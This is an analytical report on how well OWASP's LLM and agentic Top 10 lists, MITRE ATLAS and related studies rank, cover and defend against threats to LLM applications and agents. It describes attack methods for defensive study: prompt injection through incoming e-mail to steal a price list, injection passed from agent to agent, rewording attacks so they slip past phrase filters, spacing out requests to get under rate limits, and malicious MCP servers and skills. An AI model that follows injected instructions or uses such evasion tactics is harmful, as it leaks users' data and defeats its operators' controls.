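Ma and colleagues also concluded that nobody could reliably automate their sorting, because existing records don't show precisely whether the model was necessary. OWASP's classifiers worked from the same kind of record, although their task was to choose a risk. People find the task difficult too. Before discussing their differences, the two annotators in the GitHub study had a Cohen's kappa of 0.76, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is good, but a classifier trained or checked on such labels would inherit some of their uncertainty.

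### Unpublished incidents and famous risks

Many applications that read strangers' e-mails or web pages run on their supplier's own servers. The supplier can fix them without asking customers to install anything, so it has less reason to publish a CVE record. Microsoft did obtain a CVE number for EchoLeak, but an in-house assistant's flaws normally get none. Both studies above drew on open-source software, so they can't show how many injections against hosted services went unrecorded.

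New reporting laws could increase the share of incidents that companies disclose. But Constantin (2026) notes in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is* that Europe's newest reporting duty, which began on 11 September 2026, is not aimed at excessive agency. Even after that date, incidents in which an agent misused its permissions might not become public.

Voters could also have ranked prompt injection too high, whatever the true number of incidents. It has a memorable name and has led every edition, including the first, when, according to Wilson, the risks were purely theoretical. Voters in 2026 very likely knew it had come first last time. Advait Patel, a security engineer who spoke to ReversingLabs, says the vote reflects what practitioners worry about and focus on, while the data records what has caused harm. Practitioners can focus on a risk because it is often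 discussed, as well as because it is dangerous.

Fame can't fully explain the ranking, though, because voters raised Excessive Agency from sixth in 2025 to about the place that the incident data supported. Researchers have also demonstrated prompt injections against widely used products, so voters were ranking a real problem.

### What would settle it

These explanations can all be partly true. They do predict different things, so suitable data could show how much each contributes.

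| Explanation for the gap | What one would expect to find | Data that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Defences stop most injections | Many attempts, and more successes where a control is missing | Logs of blocked attempts; tests of one product with a control on and off |
| Records name the consequence | Many more injections after relabelling | A random sample of OWASP's records, labelled by people who may use several labels |
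| Suppliers and victims don't publish | A larger share of injections in private records than in public ones | Confidential case files from suppliers, insurers and incident investigators |
| Voters follow fame | A lower rank for injection when the ballot omits its name | A vote on short descriptions of attacks and their likely losses |

Relabelling would be the easiest test because OWASP already has the records. A random sample of 500 records would be enough to estimate a share of around 10% to within about three percentage points.

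The defence effect is harder to test. Comparing companies with and without a control could mislead, because a bank probably attracts more attacks than a bakery and also buys more protection. Testing the same product with the control on and off avoids this problem, but shows only how well the control stops the attacks that the testers chose. Measuring how often attackers try would still require logs from real use. Until such data exist, labelling has the best direct support of the four explanations. The defence effect is plausible, but several other causes could have produced the same number.

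### Earlier editions and the agentic list

Practitioners' judgement determined the order in the 2023 and 2025 editions, with no comparable check. Wilson says 2026 was the first time in three years that the project had enough data to influence its decisions. OWASP (2024) announced the 2025 edition in November 2024, seven months before EchoLeak became public and before GitHub had published any of the advisories in the study by Shifat and colleagues. A change in rank between 2025 and 2026 can therefore reflect the new method as well as a change in the risk. To find out whether practitioners have become more worried about misinformation, a reader would need to compare the two votes, not the two published lists.

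The Top 10 for Agentic Applications still relies on expert judgement, supported by selected incidents. In OWASP's December 2025 announcement of the list, Wilson said agents had moved from experiments to real deployments that year, so there was little history to count. The six cases in the launch post show that those failures can happen, but not that goal hijacking is more common than memory poisoning, or that either is more common than the four risks without a named case. Someone had to notice these cases and think them worth reporting, so the selection is open to the same biases as the larger count, with far fewer cases to average them out.

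## How much of the threat landscape do the catalogues cover?

A ranking orders only the risks already on a list, so even a perfect ranking can't show what the list leaves out. How much it leaves out is a question of coverage, which is the share of a stated set of threats that a catalogue addresses. Nobody has a complete register of threats to LLM applications, so anyone publishing a coverage figure first has to choose or write a set of threats, and that choice can determine the figure.

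*Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) matches the ten risks in OWASP's 2025 LLM list to entries in CWE, MITRE's list of weakness types. It finds at least one match for nine of them, all except misinformation. The OWASP list would cover only a small part of CWE, because most of CWE concerns ordinary software. This difference in coverage doesn't show which catalogue is better. The count of nine also depends on some generous matching. The paper pairs prompt injection with CWE-1427, which describes it directly, but also with the entries for SQL injection and cross-site scripting.

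People who compare catalogues to justify a new one are likely to favour their own. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) rated several catalogues on seven dimensions, such as supply chain, content safety and the handling of images and audio. ATLAS received one "Yes", two "Partial" and four "No", while Cisco's own framework received "Yes" on all seven. The two were about the same size at the time, with 152 techniques and sub-techniques in Cisco's framework and 140 in ATLAS. Some of the ratings reflect real differences, since ATLAS doesn't classify harmful content. But ATLAS's "No" for agents and tools is hard to reconcile with the agent techniques that MITRE had added to it three months earlier.

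### Sixteen frameworks against 193 threats

*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, March 2026) is a much more detailed attempt. It scores 16 frameworks against 193 threats to systems in which several agents divide up work, exchange messages and often share a memory. The frameworks include OWASP's agentic Top 10 and ATLAS, as well as policy documents such as the US defence department's strategy for responsible AI. One of the threats is an approval screen that hides what the user is approving. For example, an employee approves "Update customer record", and the agents change a production database directly.

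For each threat, a framework could score 1 (minimal guidance), 2 (moderate, indirect coverage) or 3 (a direct and specific mitigation). The scale has no zero, so a framework that doesn't address a threat at all still scores 1. Nguyen and colleagues count a threat as covered if it scores at least 2. The right-hand column below shows coverage if only a 3 counts.

| Framework | Threats scored 2 or 3 | Threats scored 3 |
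|---|---|---|
| OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications | 65.3% | 14.5% |
| Generative AI toolkit from the US defence department's AI office (CDAO) | 62.2% | 4.7% |
| ATFAA-SHIELD, by two members of Amazon Web Services | 62.2% | 3.1% |
| MITRE ATLAS | 52.8% | 9.8% |

OWASP covers 126 threats (65.3%), but its guidance for 98 of them is only moderate or indirect. Under the stricter threshold, ATLAS moves from fourth place to second.

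A score of 2 is easy to get. A 2023 framework from ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, reaches 50.8%, two points behind ATLAS, although Nguyen and colleagues write that it contains no guidance on prompt injection or on trust between agents. Its score comes mainly from general advice on access control, supply chains and audit logs. That advice helps against many attacks on agents, but a developer who hears "50.8% coverage" will probably expect more.

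Non-determinism had the lowest average score across the 16 frameworks, at 1.231. An agent can respond to the same request with different plans, so a system that passes a safety test once may fail it later. A catalogue of attackers' techniques would naturally cover this poorly, because it is a property of the model and not something an attacker does. Data leakage scored second lowest, at 1.340, which is more surprising, because OWASP ranks Sensitive Information Disclosure second and ATLAS has a tactic for getting data out. But many of the 34 data leakage threats are specialised, such as working out private data from the traffic of a load balancer, which distributes requests among servers.

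The frameworks also cover much more together than separately. Only five of the 193 threats score 1 in every framework, so the 16 documents cover the other 188 (97.4%) at least indirectly. Three of the five concern two specialised planning methods, Monte Carlo tree search and hierarchical task networks. Another is the leftover category "Other Multi-Agent Trust Exploitation Risks", which no catalogue could reasonably be expected to address. For a company prepared to read several catalogues, finding the relevant advice may be a larger problem than gaps in coverage.

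### Can every category be below half?

Nguyen and colleagues write in their abstract that "no reviewed framework achieves majority coverage of any single category". If coverage means the share of threats with a score of at least 2, this contradicts OWASP's overall coverage of 65.3%. The overall figure is a weighted average of the shares in the nine categories, so it can exceed 50% only if the share in at least one category does.

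The category scores also contradict the abstract. OWASP's agentic list averages 2.16 across the 19 identity and provenance threats, for a total of 41 points. If every threat scored 1, the total would be 19. The other 22 points must come from threats that scored 2 or 3, and each of those adds at most two, so at least 11 of the 19 threats (58%) scored 2 or 3. By the same calculation, ATLAS covers at least 19 of the 34 trust exploitation threats.

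A chart caption in the paper suggests that the sentence was supposed to mean that no category reaches an average of 1.6 across the 16 frameworks. Nguyen and colleagues treat 1.6 as the level at which most frameworks offer meaningful coverage. The average includes policy documents that few people would consult about attacks, and one framework could still cover most of a category when the average is below 1.6.

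The sentence in the abstract doesn't quite hold even as a statement about the group. Memory poisoning averages 1.578, just under the threshold. If every score above 1 in that category were a 2, 57.8% of the scores would count as coverage, so an average below 1.6 doesn't rule out a majority. The abstract's sentence is best ignored, but the 65.3% is consistent with the other figures in the paper.

### Where the 193 threats came from

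Nguyen and colleagues started from an 86-chapter technical description of agent systems. They prompted a generative model to look for threats in each component, which produced about 1,700 candidates. One professional with an NVIDIA certification in agentic AI did an initial review, and the team revised or removed threats that were redundant, wrong or out of scope. Each of the 193 items is a group of related threats, and the one on Kubernetes, a system for managing software across many machines, contains seven.

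AI can be useful for generating threats because a model can work through 86 chapters without fatigue and may find combinations that a group of experts would miss. But with a single reviewer, we can't tell how far another expert would have agreed. The results also depend on the source material. One of the ten parts of the technical description covers NVIDIA's NeMo software, and the threats include attacks on how administrators divide up NVIDIA's graphics chips. A team that started from Microsoft's products would have ended up with a different set of threats, and probably different percentages.

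The prompts also asked the model to explain how each threat differed from those already known for single AI systems, so that it would not repeat what NIST had published. This makes sense in a search for new threats, but it excludes some of the threats that existing catalogues cover best, so 65.3% can't be an estimate of OWASP's coverage of all threats to agents.

Every item counts equally, however much damage it could do. Injection has seven items, while non-determinism has 34, nearly 18% of the total. A catalogue with perfect advice on prompt injection and nothing else would score 3.6%, although practitioners ranked that risk first in OWASP's vote. The set also doesn't distinguish attacks that have happened from those that only could. Nguyen and colleagues state that the threats they list are plausible but don't necessarily correspond to confirmed vulnerabilities, and they are still searching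 the literature for evidence on each one.

The study also compares OWASP's December 2025 list with a spring 2025 release of ATLAS, from before MITRE added its techniques for agent memory, configuration and tools. The 52.8% score therefore describes a version of ATLAS that was already out of date when the study appeared. The current release would very likely score higher, but finding out by how much would require repeating the scoring.

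### Three threat modelling methods on one system

Few developers read a catalogue from beginning to end. Many use a threat modelling method, in which they diagram a system's parts and data flows and ask what could go wrong at each point. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested three such methods on a smaller company's product. The product reads customers' e-mails and PDF attachments and produces market reports for them, partly using LLMs.

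The methods were AIaaS, which builds on Microsoft's STRIDE method; ADMIn, which covers attacks on data, models and inputs; and ThreatFinderAI, a software tool that draws on ATLAS and OWASP's AI Exchange. The researchers sorted the threats from each method into the categories of OWASP's 2025 LLM list.

| OWASP category (2025) | AIaaS | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Injection | Missed | Found | Found |
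| Sensitive Information Disclosure | Found | Found | Found |
| Supply Chain | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Data and Model Poisoning | Found | Found | Found |
| Improper Output Handling | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Excessive Agency | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| System Prompt Leakage | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
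| Misinformation | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Unbounded Consumption | Found | Found | Found |

Of the nine categories that applied, AIaaS found three and the other two methods found four each. All three did well on attacks that reach the model through its data and inputs. They missed the categories about how the surrounding application uses the model, which is the part a developer who rents a model can change. These categories include how many permissions the application grants the model and whether it checks the output.

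The supply chain result shows that an analysis can miss a threat even when the catalogue it draws on includes it. ThreatFinderAI draws on ATLAS, which covers supply chain attacks, yet its analysis contained no supply chain threat. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues point out that none of the three methods has explicit elements for third-party libraries or container images in its diagrams or its threat catalogue. An analyst who goes through a diagram part by part will easily overlook a part that isn't drawn.

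Rehearsing attacks on the running system would depend less on the diagram. MITRE's *Secure AI v2 release* (2026) describes work on scripted attacks for this, and the first scenarios include prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot.

The study is small, and a "Missed" in the table doesn't prove that the product had the flaw. The researchers assigned a category only when the match was clear, which may have lowered the methods' scores by a point or two. They also surveyed seven members of the company's development team, who had read a report on the results but had not used the methods. The developers rated all three methods lowest on threats that arise between people and software, which fits the missing entries for Excessive Agency. Prompt injection, which OWASP had ranked first since 2023, was among the threats they found most valuable to learn about, and one called it "a real eye-opener".

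### Four alleged gaps

Critics of the catalogues often name the same omissions: movement from one agent to another, credentials that agents hold on someone's behalf, orchestrators (agents that assign work to other agents), and lasting memory. Some of these complaints describe an older version of ATLAS. An AI-assisted draft gap analysis from March 2026 claims that ATLAS leaves out lateral movement (spreading from one system to the next). But the draft's totals for ATLAS match those MITRE gave for the September 2025 release, which a larger release replaced two months later. The draft also proposes a new technique numbered AML.T0091, a number MITRE uses for something else.

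The claim that the catalogues omit threats involving lasting memory is wrong even for the older MITRE release, which already included AI Agent Context Poisoning. OWASP's agentic list also covers the problem, under ASI06.

**Movement between agents.** MITRE ATLAS now has a *Lateral Movement* tactic, which covers an attacker moving on to model registries, vector databases or training pipelines. MITRE names agents as valuable targets because they often have more permissions than ordinary user accounts. The description fits an intruder who breaks into one system after another better than it fits a compromised agent that sends another agent a request. OWASP's ASI07 deals with forged and altered messages, but this request would be genuine. A security team could record the attack as prompt injection in either catalogue, though that label doesn't show that the instruction came from a trusted agent.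 The source matters because, in a study that Nguyen and colleagues cite, attacks through another agent had a success rate of 82.4%, against 41.2% for direct prompt injection.

**Delegated credentials.** MITRE's ATLAS covers credential theft in some detail. *AI Agent Tool Credential Harvesting* describes an attacker using an agent to search shared documents, code repositories, chat services and note-taking programs for passwords. *Use Alternate Authentication Material* (AML.T0091) covers the next step, using a stolen access token to get past normal controls. But credentials can also cause harm without being stolen. For example, a coordinating agent might give a helper access to every customer file when the helper needs only one. OWASP addresses this in ASI03, but it fits poorly in ATLAS because no attacker has acted at that point.

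**Orchestrators.** This complaint holds up best. ATLAS appears to have no technique specifically for orchestrators, although the general techniques apply because an orchestrator is an agent. MITRE's *AI Agent*, for example, covers attackers who use a victim's agent to carry out their commands, and an orchestrator could serve that purpose very well. But orchestrators also raise a problem of their own. Nguyen and colleagues explain that the agents carrying out a plan may treat every step in it as already authorised, so one false premise at the planning stage can give several agents more access than they should have. OWASP covers the spread of such an error in ASI08 but doesn't single out the orchestrator as its source.

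Something missing from ATLAS may be in ATT&CK, MITRE's other catalogue. MITRE expanded ATT&CK's coverage of AI in October 2026 and added the AI-assisted breach of Mexican government agencies as a campaign. The breach fits more naturally there than under OWASP's Excessive Agency.

### Priorities or completeness

Catalogue makers can answer such lists of gaps by saying they never promised completeness. A top ten is meant to show people where to begin. In keeping with that aim, OWASP widened existing entries in 2026 and added no wholly new category. NIST, as Chang and colleagues note, states that the terms and definitions in its taxonomy are not intended to be exhaustive.

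This is a good answer for a team deciding what to do first. Suppose the company with the e-mail assistant has two weeks of engineering time. It will do better to restrict the assistant's tools than to read about 193 threats, most of which require several cooperating agents that it doesn't have. The omissions matter little to this company. The answer is weaker for a bank that runs forty agents under an orchestrator, because the threats a short list treats briefly may be the bank's main ones. The right priorities depend on the system, and OWASP's voters could only judge for the average reader.

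The answer fails when someone uses the list as proof that a system is safe. A customer might ask a supplier to show that its product "covers the OWASP Top 10" and ask nothing else. The supplier can honestly say yes after addressing one attack under each heading, even though each heading covers many. Researchers run a similar risk when they use the list to evaluate threat modelling methods. A method that found all ten categories would score 100% in a study like that of Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues, even if it missed everything that OWASP left out.

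The same justification doesn't apply to ATLAS, which is a knowledge base and doesn't set priorities. But MITRE's rules require evidence that a technique works, and many of the 193 threats are scenarios that a model derived from a technical description, so leaving those out is consistent with the rules. Once someone publishes a working attack of that kind, this reason no longer applies, and any further delay in adding it is documentation lag.

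## Does a catalogue entry tell a builder which defence to use?

OWASP's entry on excessive agency is a fair test of how much a catalogue helps a developer defend a product, because its advice is unusually concrete and its main example closely resembles the e-mail attack. A developer can learn from the entry which kinds of control to use. The exact settings are harder to work out, because they depend on what the company wants the assistant to do.

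### Excessive agency in the e-mail assistant

OWASP's 2025 edition offers separate remedies for excess functions, permissions and autonomy. In its example, an assistant only has to summarise a user's incoming mail, but its plug-in can also send messages. The developer can use a plug-in that only reads mail, log in to the mail service with read-only access, or make the user review every draft and press "send".

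The company's assistant is a harder case because staff also want it to search files and send mail. Suppose its developer installed a standard mail plug-in and gave it broad access to get the product working. Here is one way to apply OWASP's advice.

| Part | As first installed | After the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Mail functions | Read, send, delete and edit forwarding rules | Read and send |
| Other tools | File search, and a web-page fetcher left over from a trial | File search |
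| Mail login | Full control of the mailbox | Permission to read and send |
| File search login | One account that can open every employee's files | The employee's own login, read-only |
| Sending | Automatic | The employee reviews each draft and presses "send" |
| Deciding what is allowed | The model | The mail and file servers, which check every call against the company's rules |
| Volume | No limit | 20 messages an hour, with a log |

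The limit on volume would not have prevented the theft of the price list, since one message was enough. OWASP lists rate limits and logs separately from its preventive measures, as ways to reduce damage and notice it sooner. The employee's own login would not have prevented the theft either, since the employee was allowed to open the price list. Of the settings in the table, the review before sending is most likely to stop the attacker, but it works only if the employee notices the strange address.

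### What the developer still has to decide

OWASP recommends the minimum necessary functions and permissions, but nobody can identify that minimum before deciding what the product is for. OWASP's example assistant only summarises mail, so its user loses nothing when the developer removes the sending function. Here the same change would remove a feature that staff use every day. The company has to decide whether that feature is worth the risk or should be limited to tasks that don't involve strangers' messages.

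The builder also has to decide which actions are "high-impact", OWASP's term for those that need a person's approval. OWASP's examples are deleting documents and posting on social media. A message to a new outside address surely belongs with them, but it is less clear whether a message to a colleague or a calendar invitation with an outside guest does. A file search gives the model the price list, even though it changes nothing and seems harmless.

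Asking for approval every time takes up a lot of working time. If 300 employees each send 20 messages a day through the assistant, they have to approve 6,000 drafts, which takes almost 17 hours at ten seconds each. Chu notes that the quality of human review declines as the volume grows, so many of those approvals may offer little protection. The company could instead ask only when nobody there has written to the recipient before. If that applies to 2% of messages, 120 approvals remain. But messages to a regular supplier's mailbox would then need no approval, even if an attacker had taken it over.

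OWASP's entry also doesn't cover what an assistant should do when nobody answers a request for approval. An assistant that handles mail overnight could hold the message until morning, drop it or send it anyway. A developer whose users complain about stuck messages will be tempted to let the assistant send them.

Readers can also derive different controls from the same entry. Google's Android Developers guide, *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities*, stays close to OWASP. It describes the core problem as actions whose scope is too broad and poorly controlled, and links the possible damage to the Android permissions an app holds. For example, a model can delete a user's documents only if the app has permission to do so.

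In *Mitigating the OWASP Top 10 For Large Language Models Applications*, Fasha, Sowan and colleagues (2026) use the 2023 edition and propose output validation for excessive agency, with a separate component checking what the model produces. Their design, which they call an initial blueprint, also includes access controls and a sandbox. But if a developer adopted only the output check, the assistant would keep all its permissions and the checker would have to recognise every bad message. OWASP's 2025 entry explicitly separates excessive agency from insufficient scrutiny of output, so that developer would have addressed a different entry.

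### Which defence removed which findings

Products usually have several defences, and security tests often score them all together, so a developer can't tell which one stopped an attack. Maiorano tried to find out in *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (June 2026) by building four versions of a small dummy application and attacking each one. The application imitated a chatbot's responses but contained no language model.

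The first version had no defences. The second had only a phrase filter, which refused requests that matched any of eight patterns typical of known attacks. The third had only usage limits: a cap on the length of answers, a single permitted model and a maximum of five requests per second from one address. The fourth combined the filter and the limits, required a login to see the application's list of tools, and removed passwords and personal data from text.

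Maiorano's scanner sent 17 test attacks from five categories of OWASP's 2025 list to each version. It repeated the run ten times, and the results were identical. The table shows the number of findings, meaning responses in which the scanner detected vulnerable behaviour. One test can produce several findings because the scanner sends it to several of the application's addresses.

| OWASP category (2025) | No defences | Phrase filter only | Usage limits only | All defences |
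|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Injection | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sensitive Information Disclosure | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Excessive Agency | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| System Prompt Leakage | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unbounded Consumption | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 40 | 25 | 6 | 0 |

Maiorano says the filter stops prompt injection and system prompt leakage, and the usage limits stop unbounded consumption and sensitive information disclosure. Maiorano also says that stopping excessive agency takes the full set of defences.

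The usage limits removed every prompt injection finding, although they cannot recognise an injection, because the scanner sent its tests in quick succession from one address. Once it exceeded five requests per second, the application rejected whatever came next, including injections that would otherwise have worked. In a later test, Maiorano left 300 milliseconds between requests, and the usage limits blocked none of 60 attacks, whereas they had appeared to block at least 98% without the pause.

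The result for sensitive information disclosure has the same cause. Those tests needed several requests in a row, and the limit cut them off before anything leaked. Maiorano warns that a company that raises the limit for its heaviest users may reopen a leak that the limit had been hiding. Even if the limit stays in place, a patient attacker can space out requests to stay under it, and the e-mail attacker sends only one message, which is too few to reach it.

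The excessive agency row covers much less than OWASP's entry, because the scanner checked only whether someone could view the application's list of tools without logging in. Requiring a login for that list removed the findings, and probably would have done so without the other defences, though Maiorano didn't test it alone. The e-mail assistant as first installed could pass this test and still have its delete function, access to everyone's files and automatic sending.

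### When the attacks were reworded

An attacker can try to evade a filter that looks for certain phrases by using different ones. To measure the effect, Maiorano took a larger set of 60 attacks and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash write five new versions of each, keeping the intent but removing the telltale words.

The filter blocked 4 of the 20 original prompt injections (20%) and 5 of their 100 reworded versions (5%). For attempts to extract the system prompt, it blocked 2 of 8 originals and none of 40 reworded versions. These numbers are small, and Maiorano checked only 15 of the 300 reworded versions by hand to see whether they were still attacks. Still, given how the filter works, it is not surprising that it blocked a smaller share of the reworded versions.

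The filter's performance dropped more between the two test sets than it did after rewording. It removed every prompt injection finding in the first experiment, but stopped only one in five of the original injections in the larger set. Its eight patterns describe largely the same well-known attacks as the first set of tests, so the perfect score mostly showed that the filter recognised the attacks its author had built it to recognise. A supplier that quotes a perfect result for an OWASP category may have tested its product in much the same way.

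Maiorano also reports that rewording requests did not weaken the usage limits. But the limits blocked none of the original or reworded requests, so they had no effectiveness to lose. A cap on answer length should work whatever the wording, because it doesn't depend on the text of the request, but this experiment isn't evidence for that.

In a further test, Maiorano put a real model, again Gemini 2.5 Flash, behind the full set of defences and got exactly the same blocking rates as with the filter alone. The model's own safety training may still have helped, because the test would have missed a refusal in the model's own words. It counted a reply as blocked only if it contained the filter's standard refusal or came with an error code. Maiorano accepts that the setup can't isolate the effect of safety training.

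### One label, several defences

An entry can also be too broad to point to one defence, as Chu argues in the April 2026 survey of agent security. The survey sorts 116 papers by the layer where an attack or defence operates and by how long an attack takes to do harm. The seven layers are the model, its reasoning, memory, tools, coordination between agents, the supply of outside components, and governance, which includes logs and accountability. The four time scales are a single model call, a single session, a later session, and an open-ended period in which harmful behaviour waits for a trigger or builds up gradually.

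These layers and time scales give 28 combinations, and Chu found no published defence for seven of them. One of the seven pairs the supply of components with harm in a later session. Another pairs the model layer with the open-ended time scale, and Chu places six papers in that combination, including work on hidden triggers that survive safety training. Chu counts documented attacks in three of the seven, but the survey's own data suggest at least four.

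The figure of seven is uncertain because the survey includes only 18 papers on defences and leaves out most of what companies sell or present at security conferences. Chu also did all the coding without a second person to check it, and says that the count for any single combination is accurate to within one paper at best. One misplaced paper could therefore fill an empty combination. The survey is better evidence for the general pattern that published defences, like the attack research, concentrate on immediate attacks.

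To show the problem with labels, Chu takes documented attacks and compares the defence a builder would choose from the OWASP label with the one they would choose from the layer. Two pairs of attacks share a label.

| Attack | OWASP label (2023 edition) | Defence that Chu recommends |
|---|---|---|
| An MCP server for Postmark, an e-mail service, secretly copies outgoing mail to an attacker | Insecure Plugin Design | Verify the server's files and description before the agent loads them |
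| A project file gets GitHub Copilot to run an attacker's code | Insecure Plugin Design | Isolate the tools and mark what they return as untrusted |
| One agent passes a manipulated instruction to the next | Prompt Injection | Authenticate messages between agents and use different models for different agents |
| A program searches for a string of characters that makes a model comply | Prompt Injection | Train the model to resist such strings |

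A company that responded to the first attack by verifying its MCP servers would still be exposed to the second, in which the tools are genuine but the project file is malicious. Chu's basic point therefore stands. But Chu makes OWASP look less helpful than it is by deriving only one or two defences from each label, when the entries recommend several. Some of the labels are Chu's own interpretation, and they come from the 2023 edition. OWASP has since divided Insecure Plugin Design between Supply Chain and Excessive Agency, which roughly separates the first two attacks. The other two would still share the Prompt Injection label in the 2026 edition.

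Chu also supports the case for a defence at every layer with a theorem. Take a detector that reads data from only one layer, and an attack that changes nothing in that layer. The detector receives the same input with and without the attack, so it raises the alarm equally often:

**Pr(alarm | attack) = Pr(alarm | no attack)**

The theorem follows almost directly from the definitions, but its practical reach is limited because many attacks leave traces in more than one layer. For example, a false note in the e-mail assistant's memory eventually produces a strange call to the sending tool. The theorem also has little bearing on controls that limit what an attacker can achieve. If the assistant has no sending tool, an attacker can't use one, whether the instruction came from an e-mail, the assistant's memory or another agent. Such controls are a strength of the excessive agency entry.

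### What "8 of 10" means

Suppliers and researchers often describe a tool by how many OWASP categories it covers. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), by a team at Ant Group, presents a guardrail, a model that checks an agent's input and output text. The team sorted attacks into 185 types and compared them with three OWASP documents. The types match 8 of the 10 entries in the 2025 LLM list, 8 of the 17 threats in the longer agentic taxonomy and 6 of the 10 entries in the agentic Top 10. According to the team, the rest, such as failures that spread between agents, supply-chain tampering and false statements by the model, cannot be detected in a single message.

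A match means only that the classification includes some form of the risk. A guardrail with 8 matches out of 10 could still miss the price-list theft, which involves prompt injection, excessive agency and the disclosure of sensitive information. The guardrail first checks the user's request, but "Summarise this morning's mail" is harmless. The hidden passage arrives later, in the result of the mail-reading tool. For attacks that arrive this way, the team relies on a second check, which searches the agent's response for dangerous commands, malicious code, attack instructions, and leaked passwords or keys. A message containing a price list is none of these. The first check might catch the hidden passage if the developer also ran every incoming e-mail through it.

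The team reports detection separately from coverage, using the F1 score, which is high only if a detector catches most attacks and raises few false alarms. All four versions of the guardrail scored at least 94% on the team's own tests, and the largest scored 91.29% on attacks from five public test sets. Results in real use would probably be lower. The team discarded samples that its panel of seven models found ambiguous, and a guardrail may fail most often on those. Where the public test sets hid an attack in a tool's output, the team extracted the attack and tested the guardrail on that text alone. In the e-mail assistant, the guardrail would have to find the attack inside an otherwise ordinary message.

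King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, study a different source of evidence, the operating system's record of which programs an agent's tools start, which files they open and which network connections they make. Their test collection, ACE, contains 4,047 recorded sessions, some with attacks and some without. It fully represents 11 of 25 OWASP threats and partly represents three more. The 25 are the ten entries in the 2025 LLM list and the 15 threats in the first version of the agentic taxonomy.

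Some of those 11 are based on a single type of attack. King and colleagues assign only one type to the LLM list's excessive agency entry, an attack in which the agent runs injected commands. An assistant that sends a confidential file through its ordinary mail tool also has too much agency, but the operating system's record would probably look the same as for any other message. The researchers also designed their detectors to examine a session after it has ended, so even a perfect detector would report the theft of the price list only after the attacker had it.

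Their experiments do give developers a reason to collect both the operating system's record and the agent's messages. Detectors generally did better with the two together than with either alone, because each revealed types of attack that were hard to see in the other. ACE also includes agents that read a poisoned memory file in a new session, whereas none of the ten test sets in Chu's survey covered attacks that wait for a later session.

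### Four scanners, four opinions

Developers face a similar problem when they install a skill, because they must decide whether to trust its instructions and code. The marketplace skills.sh listed more than 1.3 million skills in October 2026, too many to review by hand, so it shows reports from several automatic scanners next to each skill. In *Skill or Threat?* (November 2026), Gao, Zhang and colleagues compared such reports.

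One of the skills they examined generates voice messages and passes an access token to a script as part of a command. Snyk rated this a high-severity risk and recommended blocking the skill. SkillSpector passed it with a medium-severity note about missing warnings to the user. Socket and Agent Trust Hub passed it without reporting a problem with the token.

To compare reports on a larger scale, Gao and colleagues mapped each scanner's categories to a common set of attack mechanisms, such as running code or abusing permissions. They did this for a group of marketplace skills and a group that an existing test set labels as malicious. For the second group, they ran three open-source scanners on each skill's main instruction file.

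| | Marketplace skills | Malicious skills |
|---|---|---|
| Skills with reports from every scanner | 386 | 317 |
| Scanners | Agent Trust Hub, SkillSpector, Snyk, Socket | Caterpillar, Cisco, SkillSpector |
| Mechanisms reported, counted once per skill | 773 | 828 |
| Reported by only one scanner | 618 (79.9%) | 682 (82.4%) |
| Reported by the most productive scanner | 72.3% | 70.3% |
| Reported by the best pair of scanners | 91.5% | 94.2% |

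The last two rows are shares of everything that the scanners in the study reported. A threat that all of them missed doesn't appear, and a false alarm counts as much as a real danger, so the study measures disagreement between scanners rather than how many threats they caught. For 80 of the 317 malicious skills, neither SkillSpector nor Caterpillar reported a mechanism that the researchers could identify, which is one hint of missed threats.

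Part of the disagreement is only about names. Cisco and Caterpillar both flagged the same installation command in one malicious skill, but Cisco filed it as a supply chain attack and Caterpillar as data exfiltration, so after translation the two reports had no mechanism in common. Gao and colleagues don't estimate how much of the 80% comes from such cases, so we can't conclude that the scanners mostly find different dangers.

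A single label can also cover several problems that need different defences. Cisco filed three findings about a skill called botroast under data exfiltration. The skill's instructions tell the agent to submit data every 24 hours if a scheduling feature is on, to collect anything in the user's workspace, and to send personal files to an outside service. A developer could turn off the schedule, restrict the folders that the agent can read, or block the outside address, but couldn't infer all three defences from the label alone. The researchers counted at least two mechanisms in 85.5% of the malicious skills. They identified some of the mechanisms with the help of a language model, and people have not yet finished checking its work.

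A company could decide which skills to reject without reading the reports, but simple rules for doing so have drawbacks. Rejecting every skill for which any scanner reported a mechanism would rule out at least 274 of the 386 marketplace skills (71%), because Snyk and Agent Trust Hub alone reported something for that many. If the company instead acted only on mechanisms that two scanners both reported, it would ignore about four fifths of all reported mechanisms, including Snyk's warning about the access token.

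## How long do defences take to reach deployed systems?

A defence protects nobody until it is running in the product. If customers install the product themselves, each customer is protected only once the defence is running in their own copy. Three things can arrive late, and each delay has to be measured separately.

| What arrives late | Best measure | What the measure misses |
|---|---|---|
| A patch for one vulnerability | The share of copies running a fixed version, counted repeatedly from the day of the patch | Copies that outsiders can't reach; hosted services without version numbers; break-ins before the patch |
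| A general control, such as narrow tool permissions | Inspection of a random sample of deployed systems, repeated over time | Private systems, unless their owners cooperate; whether the control stops attacks |
| A new edition of a catalogue | The edition named in dated audit reports and test suites | Whether the tests themselves changed |

The adoption lag also depends on what share of computers must have the patch. *SoK: Assessing the Evolution of LLM Capability in Software Vulnerability Research* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements on 8.4 million vulnerable computers. Half of them had the patch after 27 days where the software updated itself silently, and after 41 days where users had to act. If half of the remaining computers had been patched in each further period of the same length, 90% would have had the patch after about 90 and 136 days, respectively. But in other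 research the paper cites, companies sometimes needed over six months to get a client-software patch onto 90% of their machines. The last users are apparently much slower than the first, so the same patch could take six weeks to reach half of all machines and six months to reach 90%.

### One fix by Microsoft, one by every operator

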